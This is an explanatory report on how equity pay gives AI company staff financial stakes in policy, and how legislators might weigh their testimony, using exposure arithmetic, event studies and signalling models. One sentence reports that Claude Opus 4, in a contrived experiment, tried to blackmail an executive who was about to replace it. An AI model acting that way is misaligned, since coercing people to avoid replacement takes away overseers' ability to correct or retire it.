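# Equity stakes and the credibility of AI company staff in policy venues

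## Who speaks for AI companies in policy, and how they are paid

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options or other rights whose value rises and falls with the company's. Some of those staff advise governments on AI regulation. A law that limits what the company may sell can lower the value of their equity, and a large government contract can raise it. Legislators and officials therefore depend on people who know the newest AI systems well but often stand to gain or lose from government decisions. Medicine faced the same problem decades earlier, when doctors tested drugs while owning shares in the firms that made them, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from medical ethics.

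### The speakers and the venues

The head of policy usually speaks for an AI company and runs the team that drafts positions on legislation, meets officials and prepares testimony. Some companies also employ a national security lead, often a former official, who deals with defense and intelligence agencies and speaks on subjects such as chip exports. When a committee wants test results explained, the company may send a researcher who worked on the tests. Founders and chief executives also do policy work. In May 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

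One person can fill several of these roles. Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and its head of policy when he addressed a House committee on competition with China in June 2025. Tarun Chhabra spoke to a Senate subcommittee that December. The cover of *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) lists him as Anthropic's head of national security and as a visiting fellow of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, so a listener who caught only the second title would take him for an academic.

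These people meet the government in three main policy venues, where officials take advice on public decisions. At a legislative hearing, a committee invites witnesses, who submit a written statement and answer questions in public. In a comment process, an agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must address the significant points before it finishes the rule. Agencies also collect comments before any rule exists. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, it received more than 10,000 comments, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An official advisory body is a standing group that meets repeatedly and produces joint advice. The Department of Homeland Security set one up for AI in 2024 and gave seats to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia.

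Company staff play different roles in different policy venues. In a comment, they mostly present the company's position, with supporting facts such as what compliance would cost. The comment usually carries the company's name, so the reader may never learn which employees wrote it. Advisory bodies seek expert judgment from their members, and whether federal ethics law applies to a member depends on the kind of seat they hold. Testimony at hearings combines the company's position, facts and expert judgment.

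Clark's written statement, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), mixes inside information, expert judgment and company requests. Only an insider could have supplied some of its facts. Anthropic had put the R1 models of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, through tests it uses on its own systems. The updated R1 refused to answer 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark also reported that Claude Opus 4, in a contrived experiment, had tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. His expert judgments included the view that "powerful AI" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. Much of the statement is a list of what the company wanted. Clark asked Congress to strengthen export controls on advanced chips. He also asked for agencies to be able to buy directly from AI labs, and for security approvals to cover a whole family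 of models so that each new version would not have to wait for its own. He proposed giving AI help to every federal worker who handles text, images, audio or video, which would benefit companies that sell such systems.

A committee can treat an AI company's policy requests as it would any vendor's. The company's factual claims are harder to handle because the committee may have no other source for them. Clark argued that tests of this sort should stay out of public view so that developers cannot game them, which also prevents outsiders from rerunning them. He recommended that the government build its own tests, but he also noted that some risks are difficult to test for at all, and said this underscores "a need for trust in AI model developers."

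A statement can also be both a judgment and advocacy. Chhabra's main point was that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Many people with no stake in Anthropic hold that view, but acting on it would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

### How equity pay works

The two common forms of equity pay are options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set on the grant date. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. The company listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share, so the average option let its owner buy an $83 share for $2.91. A recent hire whose option price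 was, say, $80 would have gained only $3 a share, which a 4% fall in the share price would have erased. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once certain conditions hold. Its owner pays nothing for the share, so the unit keeps some value as long as the company does.

Both kinds of award vest, meaning that staff come to own them in installments, commonly over four years. Someone who leaves early usually forfeits the unvested part. A head of policy with a large unvested grant therefore has a reason to care about the company's value, and another to avoid saying anything in public that would get her fired.

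The name of an instrument can mislead about whether it gives employees a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer its shares to the public, describes a "Class E" stock for employees other than the founders. This stock carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so it gives them no such stake. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, by Victor and Woo, describes "profit units" that OpenAI's staff held when investors valued the company at roughly $27 billion. These rights to future profits were not ordinary shares, but they tied employees' wealth to the company's fortunes.

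Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff have no open market in which to sell their shares. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) points out that they may even owe tax on stock they cannot turn into cash. Companies usually address this with a tender offer, which lets staff sell some shares at a set price to outside investors or to the company itself. The price generally follows the latest funding round. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use the same valuation for its staff sale as for the fundraising then under way.

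The sums have grown quickly:

- In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, by the account in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out*. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. OpenAI had tripled the limit per person to $30 million, and about 75 people reached it.
- In February 2026 Anthropic opened a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of about $350 billion. Outside investors were the buyers, and current and former staff with at least a year's service could take part, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.
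- In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, as CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* relates from a Bloomberg report.

Before that last sale, the news site The Information had estimated that early employees and investors at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion over five years. Wilson puts OpenAI employees' share at more than $9 billion, from at least eight sales. The August purchase brings their total to about $16 billion. Many OpenAI staff have therefore already turned part of their stake into cash, whose value AI regulation can't reduce.

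Anthropic's employee share sale closed in April below the $6 billion that investors had lined up, because staff sold fewer shares than expected. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares* (2026), a brief account in a trade newsletter, attributes the shortfall to optimism ahead of the listing. If that is right, Anthropic's staff held some stock that spring that they had chosen not to sell. The shortfall is weaker evidence of any one person's motives, since that person might have kept shares for tax reasons or out of inertia.

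Former staff could join all three sales, so people can keep a stake in a company after they leave it. Clark and two other Anthropic founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI in 2021. When OpenAI ran a tender offer in late 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that the three seemed to qualify to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its employees were taking part. A witness may therefore own stock that his or her current job title does not reveal.

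After a company lists, insiders usually cannot sell their shares until a waiting period, called a lockup, ends. Anthropic's lockup ends in stages, according to the prospectus terms reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). On the first trading day, directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares. Four more batches of 303 million to 353 million shares each, not all held by staff, are released between December 15, 2026 and February 2, 2027. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the annual results, and more after each later earnings report, for about a year. An Anthropic employee who testifies in January 2027 may therefore own stock that she would have sold if the lockup had allowed it. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the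 average employee's stake at more than $40 million at listing.

### Pure-play and diversified companies

The same dollar amount of stock can be more sensitive to AI policy at one company than at another. Cameron calls Anthropic one of the few "pure-play" companies in AI, meaning that nearly all its business is AI. OpenAI is another. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft sells office software, Windows and cloud computing. A rule that made advanced AI models much more expensive to release would affect almost everything Anthropic sells but only a limited part of what Alphabet sells, so Alphabet's share price should move less.

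Staff at diversified technology companies also have a financial stake in AI, though a less concentrated one than staff at AI labs. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, and investors value all the big technology companies partly on their prospects in AI. Staff at diversified companies are also financially affected by more kinds of policy. The value of a Meta employee's shares depends on privacy and competition law as well as on AI rules, so a comment on AI from Meta may serve an interest that has little to do with its models. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, and their staff can generally sell shares soon after they vest, apart from blackout periods around earnings, so those who keep their stock have mostly chosen to.

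### What a conflict of interest is

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, who wrote *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. A primary interest is the purpose a professional judgment is supposed to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional may care about, such as money, reputation or family. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to influence the judgment more than it should. Thompson did not think secondary interests were wrong in themselves. He thought rules should focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other secondary interests, though he did not claim that it corrupts more than they do.

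The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, adopted a close variant of this definition in 2009. It defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, so nobody has to show that the conflict changed anyone's mind. This report uses the term in the same way, to mean a situation in which a personal interest could sway a judgment that is supposed to serve another purpose, whether or not it does.

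Applying the medical concept of conflict of interest to policy takes some care, because a company witness does not owe Congress the loyalty that a doctor owes a patient. When a head of policy states the company's position, the audience expects advocacy, and her stock gives her the same incentive as her job, so there is little conflict. The conflict arises when the audience asks for her expert judgment, such as an honest estimate of how dangerous a model is, and relies on her answer. Most company testimony contains both advocacy and expert judgment, often without distinguishing them.

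Some AI companies' charters add another primary interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It gave a trust the general power to elect a majority of its board, and it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested." Keeping trustees disinterested makes sense only if money might sway people who sincerely share the company's purpose.

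A conflict of interest is easily confused with bias, lying and being disbelieved. A researcher with a large stake in her company has a conflict of interest when she speaks to a committee about whether its new model is safe to release, whatever she says and however carefully she reached her view. She is biased if the stake has skewed that view, perhaps by making her quicker to accept reassuring test results than worrying ones. She can be biased while completely sincere, and may be unable to detect it. She is lying only if she says the model is safe while believing it is unsafe. Whether to believe her is up to the committee, which may disbelieve her in any of these cases, even if she is unbiased and correct.

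Distinguishing bias from lying prevents two common mistakes. The first is to treat a mention of a witness's stock as an accusation of lying, which is how witnesses often hear it. The second is to think a witness has settled the question of bias by saying she means every word, when she has only answered the charge of lying.

### The interests that remain without equity

An employee with no stock would still have reasons to favor the company. Her salary depends on the company's survival and on her standing inside it. She works in a small industry, where her next employer may remember what she said about the last one. She probably feels some loyalty to colleagues. Many people at AI companies also believe in the mission, whether that is to make AI safe or to spread its benefits, and think the world is better off if their company rather than a rival builds the most powerful systems. That belief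 can lead them to support policies that help the company without any thought of personal gain.

Equity adds to these interests because its value rises with the company's, while a salary stays much the same whether the company grows by a tenth or doubles. Stock therefore gives its owner an interest in modest policy changes that would never threaten anyone's job, such as faster federal purchasing. People can also keep their stock after they resign, when their salary stops. Finally, a rule can require people to report or sell their stock, but it can't require them to give up their loyalty or beliefs.

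The mission is the hardest of these interests to separate from the money. People who expect a company to do great good are more likely to join it and keep its stock, and owning the stock gives them a financial reason to go on expecting it. When an Anthropic or OpenAI employee speaks with conviction about the company's importance, an outsider usually cannot tell how much of that conviction came before the stock, and the employee may not know either.

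## How much a policy decision can change a staff member's wealth

An employee's exposure is how much her wealth changes for a given change in her company's value, such as one caused by a new law. If her shareholding is public, anyone can estimate her exposure with a few multiplications. Predicting how far a policy would move the share price is harder, and for many AI policies it is unclear whether the price would rise or fall.

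### The exposure calculation

The number of shares times the share price gives the value of a person's stake. Multiplying that by the percentage by which a policy would move the price gives her exposure to the policy. Multiplying again by the probability that her advice changes the policy gives what she can expect to gain, on average, from giving the advice:

*expected gain = shares × price × percentage move × probability that the advice changes the policy*

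Suppose a researcher owns 10,000 shares at $83 each, a stake of $830,000. A law that would lower the price by 5% would cost her $41,500. If her testimony had one chance in 200 of stopping that law, testifying would save her about $208 on average, which might be less than her airfare to Washington.

The last factor is how much one person's advice changes the chance that the policy passes. If a bill has a 61% chance of passing without a staff member's testimony and a 60% chance with it, the factor is one percentage point. It is usually small because a hearing has several witnesses, many committee members have already decided, and most bills never become law. A comment may be one of thousands, as it was for the White House's AI Action Plan.

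Sometimes a company's advice clearly changes a bill's text. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Anthropic worked heavily on the bill, and Fortune (2024) credited the company with amendments under which a developer would face punishment only if its model harmed the public. The bill's author also dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, in response to what the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, calls "industry advice." Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, so the amendments saved the developers nothing. Advice that changes a draft pays off only if the draft becomes law, so the last factor has to cover both steps.

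The expected gain can still be large if the stake is big enough, even with a small chance of success. If a person with $1 billion in stock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a 5% fall in its price, the expected gain from trying is $50,000.

The full product, which gives a witness's expected gain, describes the incentive of someone who calculates it. A witness who is unconsciously biased has not estimated the odds that her testimony matters, and she may respond only to the size of her stake. It therefore makes sense to consider her exposure as well as her expected gain.

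### Jack Clark and two hypothetical employees

Jack Clark, who testified for Anthropic in June 2025, now heads the company's Anthropic Institute. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the founders' holdings from the ownership table in the October 2026 filing. Clark had 242,271,840 shares, worth about $20.1 billion at the $83 offering price, so a 1% move in the price changes his wealth by about $201 million.

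That count includes 2,185,400 options. The table does not give their exercise price, but even if they were worthless, the total would fall by only $181 million, or 0.9%. A larger uncertainty is whether he still has all the shares, because the filing named all seven founders as sellers in the offering but left blank how many shares each would sell.

The choice of share price matters much more. At the $58.90 that investors paid in the spring 2026 funding round, Clark's stake is worth $14.3 billion. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reported a price of $109.92 on the afternoon of December 2, which puts the stake at $26.6 billion. When Clark testified, the company was private and worth far less. Even in February 2026, it was valued at about $350 billion. Lichtenberg estimates each founder's share of the company at 1.4%, which would have been worth about $5 billion at that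 valuation. But a policy adopted in 2025 can still affect the company's value in 2027, so the smaller figure understates what Clark stood to gain or lose from lasting changes in the law. All of these figures are before tax and don't account for the founders' pledge to give away most of their equity.

The other founders have nearly the same exposure, with holdings of 231.8 million to 244.2 million shares. The seven together own roughly 10% of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes 4.6 million shares that he has put into charitable funds. Lichtenberg leaves those out of Amodei's total, and an exposure calculation should too, because Amodei no longer gains when their value rises. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not in the table, so outsiders can't do the calculation for him.

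For comparison, a hypothetical Anthropic researcher with $5 million in stock, well below the company's estimated average at listing, would gain or lose $50,000 if the share price moved 1%. Another hypothetical employee has $5 million in shares of a diversified company that gets a fifth of its value from AI. A rule that cuts the value of that company's AI business by 5% would cut its share price by only 1%. The table applies such a rule to all three people and assumes that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing it.

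| Person | Stake | Fall in share price | Exposure | Expected gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, at $83 a share | $20.1 billion | 5% | $1.0 billion | $1.0 million |
| Anthropic researcher | $5 million | 5% | $250,000 | $250 |
| Employee of a diversified company | $5 million | 1% | $50,000 | $50 |

Dollar figures probably overstate how much more tempted a founder is than a researcher. Clark could lose $1 billion without living any differently, while $250,000 might be the researcher's down payment on a house. The two losses are the same share of their stakes. The expected gains are harder to equate, because $250 is too little to change what most people would say to Congress, but $1 million could be enough.

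### Which way a rule moves the price

The calculation so far has assumed that a rule lowers the company's value. Many rules do, by adding cost and delay, but a rule can also raise one company's value by burdening its rivals more or by making customers less afraid to buy. Investors seem to expect tougher rules to hurt the industry as a whole. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) listed the prospect of tougher restrictions, after Democratic victories in the midterm elections, among the worries that had shaken AI stocks in November.

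**Export controls.** Export controls on chips hurt chip sellers. After the Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese buyers (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). In April 2025 Nvidia announced that new restrictions blocked one of these, the H20, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). The same controls help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese rivals. An Nvidia executive who argues against them and an Anthropic executive who argues for them are therefore each supporting a policy that benefits their own stock. Controls on what Anthropic itself may sell abroad would lower the value of its stock. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company told investors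 Commerce Department export controls might return.

If developers need a license to release a model, the delay costs the most to the developer with the best unreleased model, while the paperwork burdens small companies most. Which effect is larger depends on the details of the rule. In October 2026, Anthropic was promoting its own draft bill on Capitol Hill. Lansing (2026), relying on a Politico report, writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A threshold that high would stop few releases, so the cost to Anthropic would depend mainly on how long the checks took.

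The effect on a staff member's wealth also depends on whether a policy covers the whole industry or only one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will slow its development only if the whole industry has to. An industry-wide slowdown would postpone Anthropic's revenue but leave its competitive position roughly unchanged, whereas if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose customers to OpenAI and Google. Its executives can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that they would not adopt on their own, and that rule may cost shareholders much less than it first appears.

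**Liability.** Making developers pay for the harm their models cause should lower the companies' value, and shielding them from liability should raise it. The amounts could be very large. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one costs them no more, so stock gives staff little reason to treat the two differently.

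**Audits.** Audits cost little relative to a large company's revenue. Suppose annual audits and their paperwork cost Anthropic $50 million. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so the cost would be less than 0.1% of a year's revenue at that rate, and a clean audit might persuade a cautious bank or hospital to become a customer. The same cost could bankrupt a startup, which is why people suspect large companies of favoring such rules. But that suspicion doesn't fit some bills well, such as SB 1047, which would have spared startups the cost by requiring a yearly outside audit only from the largest developers, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill* explains. Opponents still called it a plot by big AI companies, and according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they continued to do so after AI companies came out against it. Anthropic neither supported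 nor opposed the final version.

A federal law that preempts, or overrides, state AI laws would spare companies from following many sets of rules. If Congress put nothing in their place, costs would fall for every developer, but a company that had already prepared for the state rules would lose its advantage over those that had not. Anthropic might be such a company, since it endorsed California's SB 53. If Congress replaced the state laws with a strict national standard, costs could rise. A listener therefore learns little about a witness's financial interest from her support for preemption without reading the rest of the bill.

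Company filings give some evidence of whether a policy would raise or lower a company's value, but they focus on the ways it could lower it. Lansing quotes Anthropic telling investors that it has advocated rules that "could increase our compliance burdens" or slow its growth "relative to competitors." Companies write risk factors like these to warn investors, who can sue over a risk that the company hid. The lawyers therefore list almost everything that might go wrong, usually without probabilities or dollar amounts, and have little reason to explain how the same rule might help. The passage is decent evidence that regulation could hurt Anthropic, but weak evidence that the harm would outweigh the benefits or that Anthropic's policy work runs against its shareholders' interests.

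The filing also describes a risk that the exposure calculation leaves out, that speaking publicly can move the share price even if no policy changes. Stanciuc lists the kinds of retaliation that Anthropic says its public positions could provoke, including selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. The company had some experience of this in February 2026, when President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. According to Nolan, the filing warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. An Anthropic executive who criticizes the government may therefore put some of her own money at risk.

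### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a policy raises or lowers a share price. An event study compares how the price moved when the news came out with how it would probably have moved without the news.

First the researcher measures how the stock usually moves with the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies a change in stock index rules, uses daily returns from 250 to 30 trading days before the event and fits this equation to them:

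*stock's return = α + β × market's return + error*

Here α is the stock's average daily drift, and β is how strongly the stock responds to the market. The researcher then uses the fitted equation to predict the stock's returns on the days around the event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If a stock with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 rises 4% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 2.5%. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the cumulative effect.

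That number measures the effect of a policy only if the news was a surprise and nothing else important happened to the company at the same time. Researchers limit the influence of other events by studying many companies at once. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a study of how regulatory fines affect banks. The study averages the abnormal returns across all the banks, so one bank's unrelated good news has little influence on the result. With a single company and a single day, unrelated news can't be averaged out.

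### The share price on November 30, 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei shared an essay that called for federal regulation of AI. *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026), published while the market was still open, summarized the plan as including risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators placed inside the companies. Anthropic's stock closed up 15.86% at $106.45. Amodei's shares gained about $3.5 billion on paper, although a lockup kept him from selling most of them. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) mentioned both the stock's rise and Amodei's proposal in its headline.

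If the essay caused the rise, investors thought that regulation would make Anthropic more valuable, and Amodei was asking for a policy that would make him richer. If investors expected regulation to hurt the company, he was arguing against his own financial interest. Knowing which was true would help a listener judge him, but the listener can't tell from the day's closing price.

The overall market explains little of the rise. The Nasdaq gained about 1.45% that day, so even if Anthropic typically moved three times as much as the index, roughly 11.5 percentage points would remain. But nobody knew how Anthropic typically moved, because it had traded for only six days before the essay, and an event study would use about 220. The stock was also erratic enough that a 16% rise was large but not extraordinary. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that it fell 8.5% on its second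 day. On its third it fell 1.4% while the Nasdaq jumped roughly 6%. On Friday, November 27, the last session before the essay, it rose 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

There was also plenty of other news:

- Amodei said Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. AP's market report mentions this delay next to the rise and does not mention the call for regulation.
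- The company published cryptography results. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a South Korean market report, describes jumps of 11.9% at Cloudflare and 10.1% at Palo Alto Networks, two security companies, alongside the news. It also suggests that investors were buying Anthropic because it had fallen below its offering price the week before.
- Rumors circulated that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026).
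- Other technology stocks rose sharply too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) lists gains of more than 10% at Seagate and Western Digital, which make data storage.

Comparing Anthropic with similar companies would not fully separate the essay's effect from other causes. Alphabet, for example, rose 7.4% that day, but it owns part of Anthropic, so some of its gain may have come from Anthropic's. Minute-by-minute prices would be more useful. Anthropic's stock opened about 5% above Friday's close, was up almost 9% about 17 minutes later, and kept climbing through the afternoon. The case that the essay caused the rise would be much stronger if the stock had jumped only within minutes of the essay's appearance.

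The exposure calculation gives another reason to doubt that the rise in the share price shows investors expected to profit from the law Amodei wanted. An essay can affect the price through regulation only by changing the chance that regulation passes. If the essay raised that chance by five percentage points, which would be a lot for one essay, and this caused a 14% rise, the regulation itself would have to increase Anthropic's value by 280%. Investors also already knew that Anthropic favored regulation, because its filing had said so a month earlier. The essay may have moved the price in some other way, perhaps by making the company look trustworthy to customers.

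Event studies of AI news from 2026 cover products more than policy. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) sorted listed companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in the use of AI. Over the five days around a leading AI model's release, the companies that followed it most closely outperformed those that followed it least by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences on returns. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined several events that winter, including an Anthropic announcement, and found the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. It describes its results as exploratory.

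Neither study estimates how a licensing law or an audit requirement would affect the value of an AI lab, and there seems to be no good published estimate. The percentage move in the exposure calculation is therefore a guess, so anyone using the formula should try several values, both positive and negative.

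## How a listener should weigh an interested witness

A committee that knows roughly what a witness stands to gain still has to decide how much to believe her. Her testimony supports a claim only to the extent that she would be less likely to make the claim if it were false. If she would call her company's model safe whatever the tests showed, her saying so gives the committee no reason to change its mind.

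### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For testimony, this is the chance that the witness would make the statement if it were true, divided by the chance that she would make it if it were false. The listener multiplies her odds by the ratio:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a committee thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A professor who has studied the model and has no stake in the company would call a safe model safe 90% of the time. Because tests miss things, she would also call an unsafe one safe 20% of the time. She is therefore 4.5 times as likely to say "safe" when the model is safe as when it is unsafe, so hearing it from her should raise the committee's confidence from 50% to 82%. An employee with a lot of stock would call a safe model safe 98% of the time and an unsafe one safe 70% of the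 time. She is only 1.4 times as likely to say "safe" when the model is safe, so her testimony should raise the committee's confidence only to 58%. The difference of 24 percentage points is the employee's credibility discount.

| Witness | Ratio if she says "safe" | Confidence that it is safe | Ratio if she says "unsafe" | Confidence that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor without a stake | 4.5 | 82% | 8 | 89% |
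| Employee with a stake | 1.4 | 58% | 15 | 94% |

If both witnesses say the model is unsafe, the committee should find the employee more convincing than the professor. She would give this warning for 30% of unsafe models but only 2% of safe ones. Her warning is a statement against interest, meaning one that would hurt her if the committee believed it and acted on it. US courts use similar reasoning when they admit some hearsay on the ground that nobody would say something so damaging to himself unless he thought it was true.

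These percentages are invented, and a real committee would have to guess them. The hardest to guess is how often the employee would call an unsafe model safe. Experiments on disclosure suggest that people who know about an adviser's stake often still discount the advice too little. The committee should also allow for what the employee knows. If her access to internal tests meant that she called only 20% of unsafe models safe, her ratio would be 4.9, and she would be slightly more informative than the professor despite her stock.

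### Advice from a biased expert

A witness who expects a committee to discount her testimony may exaggerate to compensate, and a committee that expects exaggeration will discount her testimony more. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out where this leads in *Strategic Information Transmission*, using a model in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard example, which fits a hearing reasonably well.

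Let θ be how safe an AI model is, from 0 (nobody should release it) to 1 (it needs no rules), with every value equally likely. The witness knows θ and the committee does not. After hearing her, the committee chooses *a*, the amount of freedom to give the company, on the same scale. The two sides have these losses:

*committee's loss = (a − θ)²*

*witness's loss = (a − θ − b)²*

The committee wants to give the company as much freedom as the model's safety justifies. The witness wants it to have a little more, and *b* is the difference.

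Exact honesty can't last in this setting. A witness with a bias of 0.1 who knew that θ was 0.5 would report 0.6 if the committee took her number at face value. Once the committee learned to subtract 0.1, she would add more.

A witness with the same bias can still be credible if she is vague and says only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The committee then chooses the middle of the range she names, either 0.15 or 0.65. If she knows that θ is 0.2, she would like the committee to choose 0.3. Saying "below" gets her 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 she would get by saying "above", so she tells the truth. She would exaggerate slightly if she could, but her only way to exaggerate is to say "above", which would move the committee's choice too far.

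The cut-off is 0.3 because a witness exactly on the border must be indifferent between the two messages. The freedom she wants, the cut-off plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the committee's two choices. It follows that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)*b*, which must equal 1. L must be positive, so the largest possible number of messages is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)*b* is less than 1.

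| Bias *b* | Messages | Cut-offs | Committee's choices | Reduction in the committee's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, 2N(N−1)*b* is exactly 1 for two messages, so even two are impossible and the committee learns nothing from the testimony. At 0.05, the most reassuring message covers more than half the scale, from 0.47 to 1, while the most alarming covers the bottom 13%. Warnings in this model are therefore more precise than reassurances.

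The committee in this model knows the witness's bias and allows for it, so it is never fooled, but it learns less detail than she could give. Wolitzky notes that, with the losses this model assumes, both sides prefer the outcome that conveys more information. A witness with something true to say therefore has her own reason to want rules that make her believable.

Real hearings differ from the model in several ways, some of which help the committee:

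- The committee may not know the witness's bias, or even its direction, since the same rule can raise or lower her company's value.
- The witness doesn't know exactly how dangerous the AI model is. Two honest insiders can disagree.
- She may be sincerely biased instead of calculating. If her stock has shifted her honest estimate up by 0.1 and she makes no attempt to outguess the committee, the committee can subtract 0.1 and recover everything she knows. Sincere bias of a known size is easier to correct than strategy.
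- The model assumes she wants stricter rules for more dangerous models, just not as strict as the committee does. Someone who cared only about her shares might want the lightest rules in every case, and then no message about overall danger would be credible. Her concern for the public, or for her company's mission, is what makes her advice usable.

Even a witness who always wants the lightest rules can be informative if the committee asks her to compare two things. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one. The buyer can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Likewise, a lab employee who would play down every risk might say truthfully whether her model is more worrying on biological weapons or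 on hacking, provided that rules on either would cost her company about the same. Wolitzky warns that this result may be fragile, since it depends on the seller having no preference at all between the goods.

### What restores information

The Crawford–Sobel result depends on the speaker facing no direct penalty for lying and the listener being unable to check what is said. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began separately in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie.

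If labs can hide information but not fake it, a committee that treats silence as bad news can get nearly the whole truth from them, even when they would prefer to hide it. Suppose each lab has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The committee might first assume that a silent lab has the average score, 50. Every lab above 50 would then publish its score. The remaining silent labs would average 25, so once the committee realized this, those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the worst lab had any reason to keep quiet.

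This works only if the committee knows the score exists and can verify it. AI companies choose many of their own tests, so a company that reports no score may never have run the test. Even when a company reports a result, as Jack Clark did for DeepSeek's model, the committee may have no way to check it. Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan would partly fix this by requiring audits and placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

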